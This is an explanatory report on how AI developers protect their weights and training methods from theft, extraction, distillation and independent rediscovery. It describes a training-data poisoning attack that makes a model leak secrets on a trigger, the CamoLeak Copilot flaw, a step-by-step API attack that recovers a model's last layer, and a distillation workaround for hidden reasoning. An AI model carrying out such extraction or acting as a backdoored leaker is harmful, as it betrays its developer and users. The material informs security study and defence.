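Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their plan largely on the judgement of twenty experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts rated whether each grade of attacker, from a lone amateur (OC1) to a top-priority state operation (OC5), could carry out each kind of attack, and whether a developer could do much about it. The researchers converted the answers into five-point scores and compared the two sets to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts individually.

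The result is a list of 44 ways to steal a method, in the same nine groups that RAND used for weights. Thirty-eight come from the earlier study. The six new ones are:

- learning from former employees, who keep what they know
- elicitation, in which a spy steers an apparently ordinary conversation towards a secret
- watching or listening from outside a building, for example with a telescope or a long-range microphone
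- hiding a microphone or camera inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading somebody's screen in an office, at a conference or on a train
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later collects secrets and passes them on when it meets a chosen trigger

The first five are ways to see, hear or be told something. Any of them could be enough to steal a training method, though they would only help steal weights as a step in a bigger operation. Shoulder surfing, the least sophisticated, was tested in 2016 in experiments at 46 companies in eight countries. Testers looked for sensitive information on screens and desks and got some in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. But the testers were after any sensitive information, and a password on a sticky note is easier to recognise than a training method.

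AI tools can also leak methods. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may suggest lines from a repository that the engineer using it isn't allowed to open. CamoLeak, a flaw researchers found in GitHub's Copilot Chat in 2025, let an attacker extract source code and passwords from other people's private repositories. A developer counting the holders of its methods therefore has to include its own AI assistants.

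The experts consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, meaning spying that gets secrets from people. They worried especially about employees who let something slip in a casual conversation or a conference talk without knowing that anyone is after it. This happens easily in AI research, because researchers are used to discussing their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Some attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts thought that even an OC1 amateur could exploit weaknesses such as former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

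These ratings do not measure how often anyone tries such attacks or succeeds. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, so a high score means that many of them thought an attack was feasible. If all twenty agreed that a spy with a telescope could read a whiteboard, the attack would get the top score even if no spy had ever tried it on an AI company. Nobody tested the recommended defences against real attackers either. The choice of experts may also have affected the result, as three were specialists in human intelligence and only one in AI research. The full scores are supposed to be in an appendix, but it contains no scores, so readers cannot check the details.

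The experts' concern about people is still plausible. Conversation is an obvious way for a secret to leak if it is short enough to explain aloud and many people know it and talk to each other as part of their jobs. How much has already leaked this way is unknown.

### A theft that went to court

Prosecutors have proved at least one theft of AI secrets by an employee. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*).

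Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, while he worked at Google. Prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. At 500 words a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, less than a few phone photographs. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to stop this would also stop ordinary office work. As an insider, Ding was an OC3 attacker on RAND's scale.

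The former Google engineer stole information about Google's own AI chips, its use of graphics processors, and the cards that connect them in a network, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). This was not a recipe for training a model. Such information is extensive and detailed, so he needed documents to take it away, and those documents gave prosecutors evidence to show the jury.

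Court cases probably give a misleading picture of how methods leak, because thefts that end in a conviction are the ones somebody could detect, like the conspiracies that Grimes counted. An engineer who copies 2,000 pages leaves records on a server, but one who describes a training trick to his next employer leaves almost no evidence. Ding faces up to 15 years in prison on each espionage count, which may deter others, but a conviction can't erase what a company has already learned from stolen material.

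### Dividing methods into compartments

A developer can keep weights in one vault and let people use them without seeing them, but it cannot do this with its methods. The main alternative is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person or system access to no more of the secrets than the work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, on it. The levels are cumulative and match the same five attackers as the levels for weights.

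| Level | How the developer divides its methods | What it asks of its staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It does not; any employee can open any repository | Confidentiality agreements that cover methods explicitly |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Security training and formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Compartments with code names, software that enforces the access lists, and monitoring of what passes between them | Background checks, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices |
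| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and two people to open the most sensitive material | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of relationships, review of publications, searches on leaving |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers for the top compartments | Security clearance, no remote work, tighter travel restrictions, possibly living on site |

The study illustrates the levels with an imaginary company. One of its teams has found a recipe for training models with much less compute than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, has to decide what data to collect next and wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

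With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its communications, but Chen can still read everything in the other team's repository, and so can an attacker who tricks any employee into giving up a password.

At ISL2, Chen has no access to the repository. At her request, her manager asks the head of the other team, who sends Chen a summary of how the recipe responds to different data. She gets what she needs, and someone who breaks into her account gets the summary but not the recipe. The company has bought no new equipment, but it relies on managers to judge correctly what each person needs.

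At ISL3, software enforces the boundary. A researcher with access to the recipe's compartment writes the summary and sends it through a channel that records every transfer. The system raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. A spy who collected a little from each compartment would set off a series of these alerts.

At ISL4, two people must approve the request. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Chen's copy, and her computer's operating system tracks any document she makes from it. Because each compartment has its own encryption keys, an attacker who controlled every server used by Chen's team still could not read the recipe. Encryption does not protect what the researchers remember.

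The company could also use canary traps at this level. It would give each group a slightly different version of a training recipe, so that if one turned up outside the company, the differences would show which group had leaked it. (The company would have to choose changes that did not spoil anyone's work.)

At ISL5, Chen does not know who works in the other compartment. Her question goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it by hand on a storage device between systems with no network connection.

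Chen receives much the same summary at every level from ISL2 upwards. The higher levels protect the company against progressively better attackers who want the recipe itself, but they also slow the company down.

Dividing methods into compartments can delay the loss of all of them but may not prevent it. Suppose a company has ten important methods and a thousand people who know them, each with a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, the illustrative rate used earlier. If everyone knows all ten, the company is almost certain to have a leak within a year, and any leaker could give away all ten. If each method is known to a separate group of a hundred people, just as many people leak, but each can give away only one method. A thief who wants all ten must wait until every compartment has leaked. If the leaks are independent and all reach the same thief, the chance of that is about 1 in 11,000 in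 the first year, but it rises to 43% over five years.

Dividing a training recipe among compartments therefore protects it best when its parts are worth little separately. If a single idea is valuable by itself, compartments help only by limiting the people who know it to a hundred instead of a thousand.

### What the higher levels cost

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, which are mostly good practice that many developers may already follow. At ISL3, employees start to notice the restrictions, though defence contractors already work under similar ones. ISL4 and ISL5 change how the whole organisation works.

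The demands on staff at ISL4 extend into their private lives. They would need approval for foreign trips, would have to disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them, and could work remotely only from approved places. A dedicated team would look for suspicious patterns in their building entries, travel and communications. People in powerful roles would have to take holidays, because a colleague who takes over for two weeks may discover something irregular.

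ISL5 goes further and would restrict the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country, for example cleared Americans. Anyone moving from one top compartment to another would need a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period, so that what they know has time to become outdated. The developer might require staff to live at or next to the site. Much AI research combines ideas from several areas, so the rule that nobody may belong to two top compartments would probably disrupt the work as much as the travel and housing rules would disrupt researchers' lives.

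The experts disagreed sharply about measures that would reduce productivity. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the two sides generally did not dispute that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the methods were worth that expense. They were similarly split over soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Most experts from intelligence work thought these essential against a hostile state, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Each group may have been giving most weight to the attacks it knew best.

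Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends on how much they would slow research, which the study did not measure. If they slowed it by a fifth, the developer would lose about two and a half months of progress every year. On purely commercial grounds, that would be worthwhile only if theft would otherwise have shortened the developer's lead by more than that. If the main worry is that a method could help someone build a weapon, a developer or a government might accept a much greater loss.

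### A forecast from April 2025

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) tried to predict how fast security would improve. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' scenario about rapid AI progress. In that scenario, "OpenBrain" stands for the leading American developer and "DeepCent" for the leading Chinese one. Dean split RAND's five security levels into one scale for weights and another for algorithmic secrets, more than a year before RAND did the same.

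He forecast that OpenBrain would reach level 5 on both scales by December 2027. The forecast is about a scenario and depends on large amounts of AI labour speeding up the security work.

That assumption is reasonable for some of the work. AI systems could help write secure software, check it for faults and watch for suspicious transfers. They would do less to speed up constructing and accrediting an isolated building or vetting hundreds of researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this work can take years, and they advise any developer that thinks it may one day need ISL5 to start planning now, probably with help from national security agencies. A developer that had not started by late 2026 would have trouble meeting Dean's date, however much AI labour it had.

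Dean's forecast also has both scales reaching level 5 by the same date, although RAND's later work suggests that methods should be harder to secure than weights. A developer that guarded its methods as tightly as it can guard its weights would have to deny its researchers access to their own research.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals weights can run the model immediately, while someone who steals a training method must first build a model but can reuse the method to build more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think some methods are worth more than any single model.

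They illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A rival that stole the technique before researchers published it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful, even though the theft would not have given it a model to sell.

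Stealing training methods can greatly benefit a rival that is already well equipped. At the rate of progress cited earlier, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much compute to train an equally good model. If the stolen methods cut the cost of a training run from $300 million to about $100 million, a thief with $100 million to spend can train a model it could not otherwise have afforded, and it will save money on the next one too. A thief with no chips, data or skilled engineers gains almost nothing unless it sells the methods to someone who has them.

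Attackers therefore rank differently for the two kinds of theft. A criminal gang might want weights, which it can run on rented hardware, but it has little use for a recipe that calls for tens of thousands of chips. A leading state or a large competitor might prefer the recipe. Post-training and inference methods are an exception, because many take little compute to apply. A small group could use a stolen one to get better results from a model whose weights are already public, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to these methods.

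Once a method has leaked, the developer cannot simply issue a new one, as it could with a key. The method still works as well as before, but the developer has lost its advantage over whoever else now knows it, and can regain that advantage only by finding something better. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, then eight months from now a thief who took everything today and learned nothing more would need twice as much compute as the developer to get the same result. After two years, the thief would need eight times as much.

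Progress in research thus partly does for methods what regularly changing the key does for a cipher. It is less reliable, because a rival able to use stolen methods can usually improve on them, and a spy still employed at the company will learn the new methods too. Some methods give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years, depending on how soon something better replaces them or someone else has the same idea.

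## Can rivals get the same capability without stealing the secret?

A rival can study the answers a developer sells, or work out the methods for itself, without breaking into the developer's servers or hiring away its researchers.

A good cipher's key stays secret even from an attacker who can choose any text and see it encrypted. Customers of an AI service have the same kind of access, since they can send any text and read the response. But developers train models to give good answers, and good answers inevitably reveal some of what the model has learned.

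### Recovering weights from answers

A model's answers can even reveal some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 through the company's ordinary paid interface.

A language model converts the text so far into a list of hidden numbers, and its last layer turns these into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores cannot all vary independently, because there are far more tokens than hidden numbers. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens but at most 8,192 hidden numbers.

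Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and two hidden numbers, a and b, and its last layer computes the scores a, b and a + b. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so an outsider who collects the scores for a few prompts can infer that they come from only two numbers. With a real model, the outsider sends thousands of random prompts until every new list of scores is a weighted sum of earlier lists. The number of independent lists equals the number of hidden numbers, called the model's width. The lists also reveal the last layer's weights, apart from one ambiguity, which is that many different last layers would give the same scores if the layers below them changed to match.

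OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. To work out the other scores, the team raised four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fifth that they left unchanged, repeating this across the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, that takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt.

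| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed that the widths were right. OpenAI and Google, whose interface had the same weakness, then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack is about ten times cheaper when a customer can both adjust the scores and see the probabilities, so one simple defence is to stop customers from using the two features together.

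This attack was the first to extract precise weights from a commercial language model by asking it questions, but it recovered only the last layer, which in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA holds about 0.4% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, whose calculations are not simple multiplications, and nobody can run the last layer without them.

Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness at the same time. Carlini's team withheld the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request, and Finlayson's published an estimate of 4,096. Later researchers have done more to combine the attack with other techniques than to improve the attack itself. *Clone What You Can't Steal* (Gharami and colleagues, 2025), for example, recovers the last layer and then trains a small substitute for the layers beneath it, but it does this only for a small public model.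 Nobody seems to have published a way to recover all the weights of a commercial language model from its answers.

### Copying abilities instead of weights

A competitor rarely needs the exact weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish fidelity, where a copy gives the same answer as the original to every input, from accuracy, where it does some set of tasks as well as the original. A company that wants to sell a good coding assistant needs only accuracy.

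Rivals usually get the capability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The rival writes prompts for the skills it wants, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts, then reward the attempts that get good grades. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation gives the rival some of the benefit of the stronger model's weights and training methods without access to either.

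Rivals can train a model on another model's answers, but it is less clear how much of its capability they gain. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small public models on answers from ChatGPT. Raters at first thought the results nearly as good as ChatGPT's. Closer testing showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had hardly improved at tasks the copied answers did not cover.

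*s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) is more worrying for developers. The researchers trained a public model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, selected from about 59,000, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The training took less than half an hour on 16 accelerators, and the new model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%.

These results are compatible. The public model that *s1* started from was much stronger than the public models of 2023 and had probably already learned most of the mathematics, so the examples mainly taught it to reason at length before answering. Distillation seems to work best for a rival that already has a good model and wants to add a particular skill.

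### The campaigns that developers reported in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with the model, mostly through services that resell access.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
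|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

The 16 million exchanges need not have cost much. If an average answer had 1,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, figures chosen only for illustration, they would have produced 16 billion tokens for $240,000. Training a leading model costs hundreds of times as much. DeepSeek's share was much smaller than MiniMax's, but still more than twice the number of answers collected for *s1*.

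Developers can try to hide the most useful part of an answer. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this kind of obstacle by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led to that answer. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic discovered what it was doing. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

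A single distillation request looks like ordinary use. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. It can ban the accounts, but resellers open new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared data about such attempts since April 2026, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

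OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek and others were using disguised distillation to "free-ride" on its investment, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Anthropic returned to the subject in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ThePrint reports that Anthropic this time accused seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, and said the largest campaign was one it linked to Alibaba.

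### How good the evidence is

Most of this evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same activity in some cases. But it published no records that outsiders could check. It competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for limiting their access to chips.

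None of the three accused labs had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge about OpenAI's models. In 2025 it told *Nature*'s referees that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, although the web pages used to train the underlying model may have contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

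In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released on 16 July. He cited information held by the American authorities. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge in a statement that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said there was no evidence, that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that the gap between American and Chinese releases was too short for the accusation to make sense.

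The last argument has some force but supports a narrower conclusion than the ministry draws. Fable dates only from June 2026, so Moonshot can hardly have used it for the long first stage of training such a large model. It could still have used Fable, or earlier versions of Claude, to refine a model it had already trained.

Evidence from outside the dispute has not settled it. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. A model trained on Claude's answers would be expected to do this, but a model could also learn the name from the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online.

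The other piece of evidence comes from government tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, which measured how far K3 could turn each of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 averaged 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none. Yet K3 had scored close to the American models on general tests. The Decoder suggests this is because Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so anyone who distilled Claude would have collected few examples of it. The results fit that explanation, but Moonshot may instead have put less work into hacking than into coding.

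### What a developer can keep out of its answers

If that explanation is right, distillation can only copy abilities that the developer offers to the public. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, which ordinary customers cannot do. Someone who wants those hacking skills therefore has much more reason to steal the weights, because a thief can remove the safeguards. There is also much more reason to steal the weights of a model that the developer uses only internally.

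In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, responds to people who ask why anyone should guard weights that a rival can distil. He argues that the effect of distillation is sometimes overstated. Even if DeepSeek built R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which he had not seen anyone demonstrate conclusively, R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests. He concedes that distillation is hard to prevent without making the product less useful.

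A rival will take whichever route is cheaper. Distilling an ordinary commercial skill such as coding can cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so spending tens of millions on guarding the weights will not keep that skill from a competitor. The same spending may be worthwhile for abilities that the developer does not sell.

### Finding the method independently

A rival can also discover a training method on its own, and the best-known case is the reasoning model. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept the method secret but announced that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the successful ones. It also said that results kept improving as the model spent longer on training and on thinking. Other developers now knew that the approach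 worked and roughly what to try.

Google released a reasoning model in December 2024. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper describing how it was trained. In the simplest version, DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. The model began to write longer and longer reasoning without any examples to copy. The same week, Moonshot published a similar method for its model Kimi k1.5.

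So two other companies took about four months to find and publish a method of this kind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a comparison based on a set of machine learning tasks, also finds a gap of four months between o1-preview and R1, which it calls the first really capable open reasoning model. By the same measure, open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek did much of the work itself. It published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. If so, R1 is an example of several groups approaching the same idea at once, as Carlini's and Finlayson's teams did with OpenAI's interface. A researcher who tries a better training method sees the scores go up, whereas someone guessing a random key gets no such hint of progress.

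The four months start from the day OpenAI released its model, but the company must have had the method for some time before that. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later press reports linked to o1. If those reports were right, OpenAI had at least part of the method about fourteen months before R1. A developer measuring how long its secrets last should count from the date of discovery, which outsiders usually don't know.

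### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, more often than they measure how long a method stays secret. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score for each model. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model matched the best closed model of four months earlier, on average. Epoch counted a match if the closed model was not significantly better. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the gap was six months.

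| What was compared | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hacking skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyber abilities. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as one released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The newest estimate,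 from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts a later version of the same model six to seven months behind.

The real gaps may be wider than the measured ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so Epoch's four-month gap could be nearly eight months. Closed developers also do not release everything they have. However, the paper notes that researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

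These lags show roughly how long a developer's advantage over the best open model lasts, whatever combination of routes others use to catch up. They don't measure how long a particular secret lasts. Suppose a developer has a method that cuts training compute by a third. A rival that never discovers the method can still match the result by using 50% more compute than the developer, and the lag will then be short even though the secret was kept. Another rival might learn the method on the first day but lack the chips to use it, which would make the lag long. Distillation can also shorten a lag without revealing any method.

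The open model also removes the need for anyone other than its developer to steal anything. A criminal who needs only the hacking skills that frontier models had six months ago can download a model that has them. Using it may also cost less. AISI estimates that an attempt at its simulated network attack cost $85 with the two Claude models and $46 with GLM-5.2.

### Does compute do the work of a key?

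Brundage points out that methods are useful only to people with the hardware to run them. If hardware is the real obstacle, compute might serve the purpose Kerckhoffs intended for the key, which was to keep a rival out even if the rival knows the whole design.

A developer can publish the number, type and location of its chips without giving rivals any more compute. Employees can reveal a secret in conversation or remember it when they change jobs, but they can't transfer chips that way. Chips can still reach rivals through rental or smuggling. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of buying servers with restricted Nvidia chips and of using more of them in Thailand.

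Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. In 1964, American officials tested how much secrecy mattered by asking how easily an "Nth country", the next to get the bomb, could design one. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, gave the job to physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons, and allowed them to use only public sources. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been.

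Three physicists took part, usually two at a time. They chose the harder of the two known types of bomb because designing the simpler one would have proved too little. After about two and a half years they had a design, and the laboratory's experts judged that it would probably have worked.

The experiment somewhat overstated what an Nth country could do. Its physicists had an American education, a good library and answers from people who had built bombs, and they stopped at a paper design. The experiment still suggested that keeping the design secret was a weak barrier, even though the government had classified the subject for two decades. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the designers of the first one.

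Getting enriched uranium or plutonium remained the obstacle to building a bomb. Well over 80% of the wartime American bomb project's budget went to the plants that made these materials, and only about 4% to the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the weapons. Governments have since based much of their effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons on accounting for these materials, which inspectors can weigh and lock up.

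AI developers are in a similar position, because their methods spread more easily than the means to use them. Anthropic argues that this applies to distillation too, since a company needs advanced chips to distil a model at scale. But chips are a weaker barrier than plutonium. Manufacturers make millions of them for ordinary commerce, so an inspector would have far more to count, and the number needed for a given result changes over time.

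### A barrier that gets lower every year

International inspectors assume that anyone with 8 kilograms of plutonium might be able to build a bomb, and physics keeps the required amount from falling very far. AI training, by contrast, has become about three times more efficient each year. If the plutonium requirement fell at that rate, about 300 grams would be enough after three years.

At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a third as many in a year and a twenty-seventh as many, or about 4 × 10²⁴, in three years. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model had a reported cost of $5.6 million and, Epoch estimates, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same price per operation, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million, and 4 × 10²⁴ would cost less than $7 million.

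The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the figure cited earlier, with a range of five to fourteen months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year. Later that year, the researcher Aaron Scher compared the scores of recent models with the compute behind them in a post titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

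| Fall in compute needed | Basis | What a 10²⁶ result costs after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold a year | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' range | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.8-fold a year | Their central estimate | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 4-fold a year | Amodei's guess | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.3-fold a year | Fast end of Ho and colleagues' range | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold a year | Scher's high figure | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, since a single modern accelerator could do that much work in about two weeks. But sudden drops do show up in the data. Epoch AI lists estimated training compute next to many of its scores, and a few pairs of models show how much the answer depends on which ones a researcher compares:

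| Earlier model (score) | Later model (score) | Time between them | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (133) | 21 months | 6-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (142) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142) | 3 months | 8-fold |
| Grok 4, July 2025 (147) | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (148) | Under 7 months | 86-fold |

The GPT-4 pair implies a rate of nearly threefold a year, in line with the older estimate, although the later model is also clearly better. The other two pairs imply far higher rates, but there are reasons to distrust them. Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative. Developers also differ in efficiency at any one time, so a pair may compare an inefficient company with an efficient one. If the later model learned from a stronger model's answers, its compute total leaves out the compute that went into the stronger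 model, so the fast rate would partly reflect distillation.

Evidence also suggests that small developers gain less from algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues used small models to test individual improvements from 2012 to 2023. The improvements they could test or find in the literature accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues' work implied a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. Most of the rest came from changes that help larger models more, above all the switch to the transformer. The costs of a group with a few dozen chips will therefore probably fall more slowly than a large company's.

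Even the slow end of the range would cut the compute needed for a given result to about a sixth in three years. A law that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would by then miss a smaller run that produced a model as dangerous as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. As Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), compute protects a lead better than it protects any fixed level of ability, because better efficiency lets more people reach a given level but also lets whoever has the most chips go further than before. If efficiency triples each year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips may be able to train today's best model in about two years, but the leader will have had that time to train something better.

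## How can an AI developer reduce what it must keep secret, and at what cost?

If rivals can match much of a developer's work within months, the developer has good reason to guard fewer things and guard them better. Reviewers have urged the American government to do the same with its secrets since the 1950s. The government has taken only some of their advice, but their arguments and the reasons the reforms stalled also apply to a company.

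### Governments that tried to keep fewer secrets

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, estimated how long technical secrets last. It guessed (its word) that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but warned against counting on more than one year for anything vital. It gave no data for either figure.

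The two figures are compatible. If secrets come out at a constant rate and last five years on average, about 18% come out in the first year and 63% within five. Anyone who can accept only a one-in-five risk of exposure should therefore plan for a secret to last about a year.

The task force was considering independent discovery as well as spying. Britain and China had both developed hydrogen bombs without much delay, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. The task force also suspected that classification sometimes kept information from America's friends more effectively than from its enemies.

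It thought the Pentagon could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90% and enforce the rules more strictly for the rest. Secrets would normally expire after one to five years unless there was clear evidence for keeping them longer. (Under the rules of the time, Top Secret technical papers could take twelve years to become public.) Research and early development would mostly be open. The technical secrets most worth keeping were detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and even these became hard to keep once a weapon was in service and many people knew about it. Where operations had to be secret, the best protection was to change their pattern often.

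An AI developer that followed this advice would publish its early research and keep its weights and finished training recipes secret. But early research is harder to separate from finished recipes in AI, because one short idea may account for most of a recipe's value. The advice also came entirely from scientists and engineers, who had to work under the restrictions and stood to gain from openness.

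In 1997 the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reached a similar conclusion about the government as a whole in *Protecting Secrets and Reducing Secrecy*. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* reports that about three million officials and contractors could classify information, and that they made some 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995. The commission argued that "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall". People stop taking a secrecy stamp seriously when they see it on harmless papers, and loyal officials had come to leak almost routinely in policy disputes.

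The commission proposed a law under which officials would have to weigh the benefits of disclosure before classifying anything, and leave it unclassified if they had significant doubt. Secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency renewed them based on current risks. After thirty years, an agency could keep a secret only by showing that releasing it would harm a person or the government's ongoing work.

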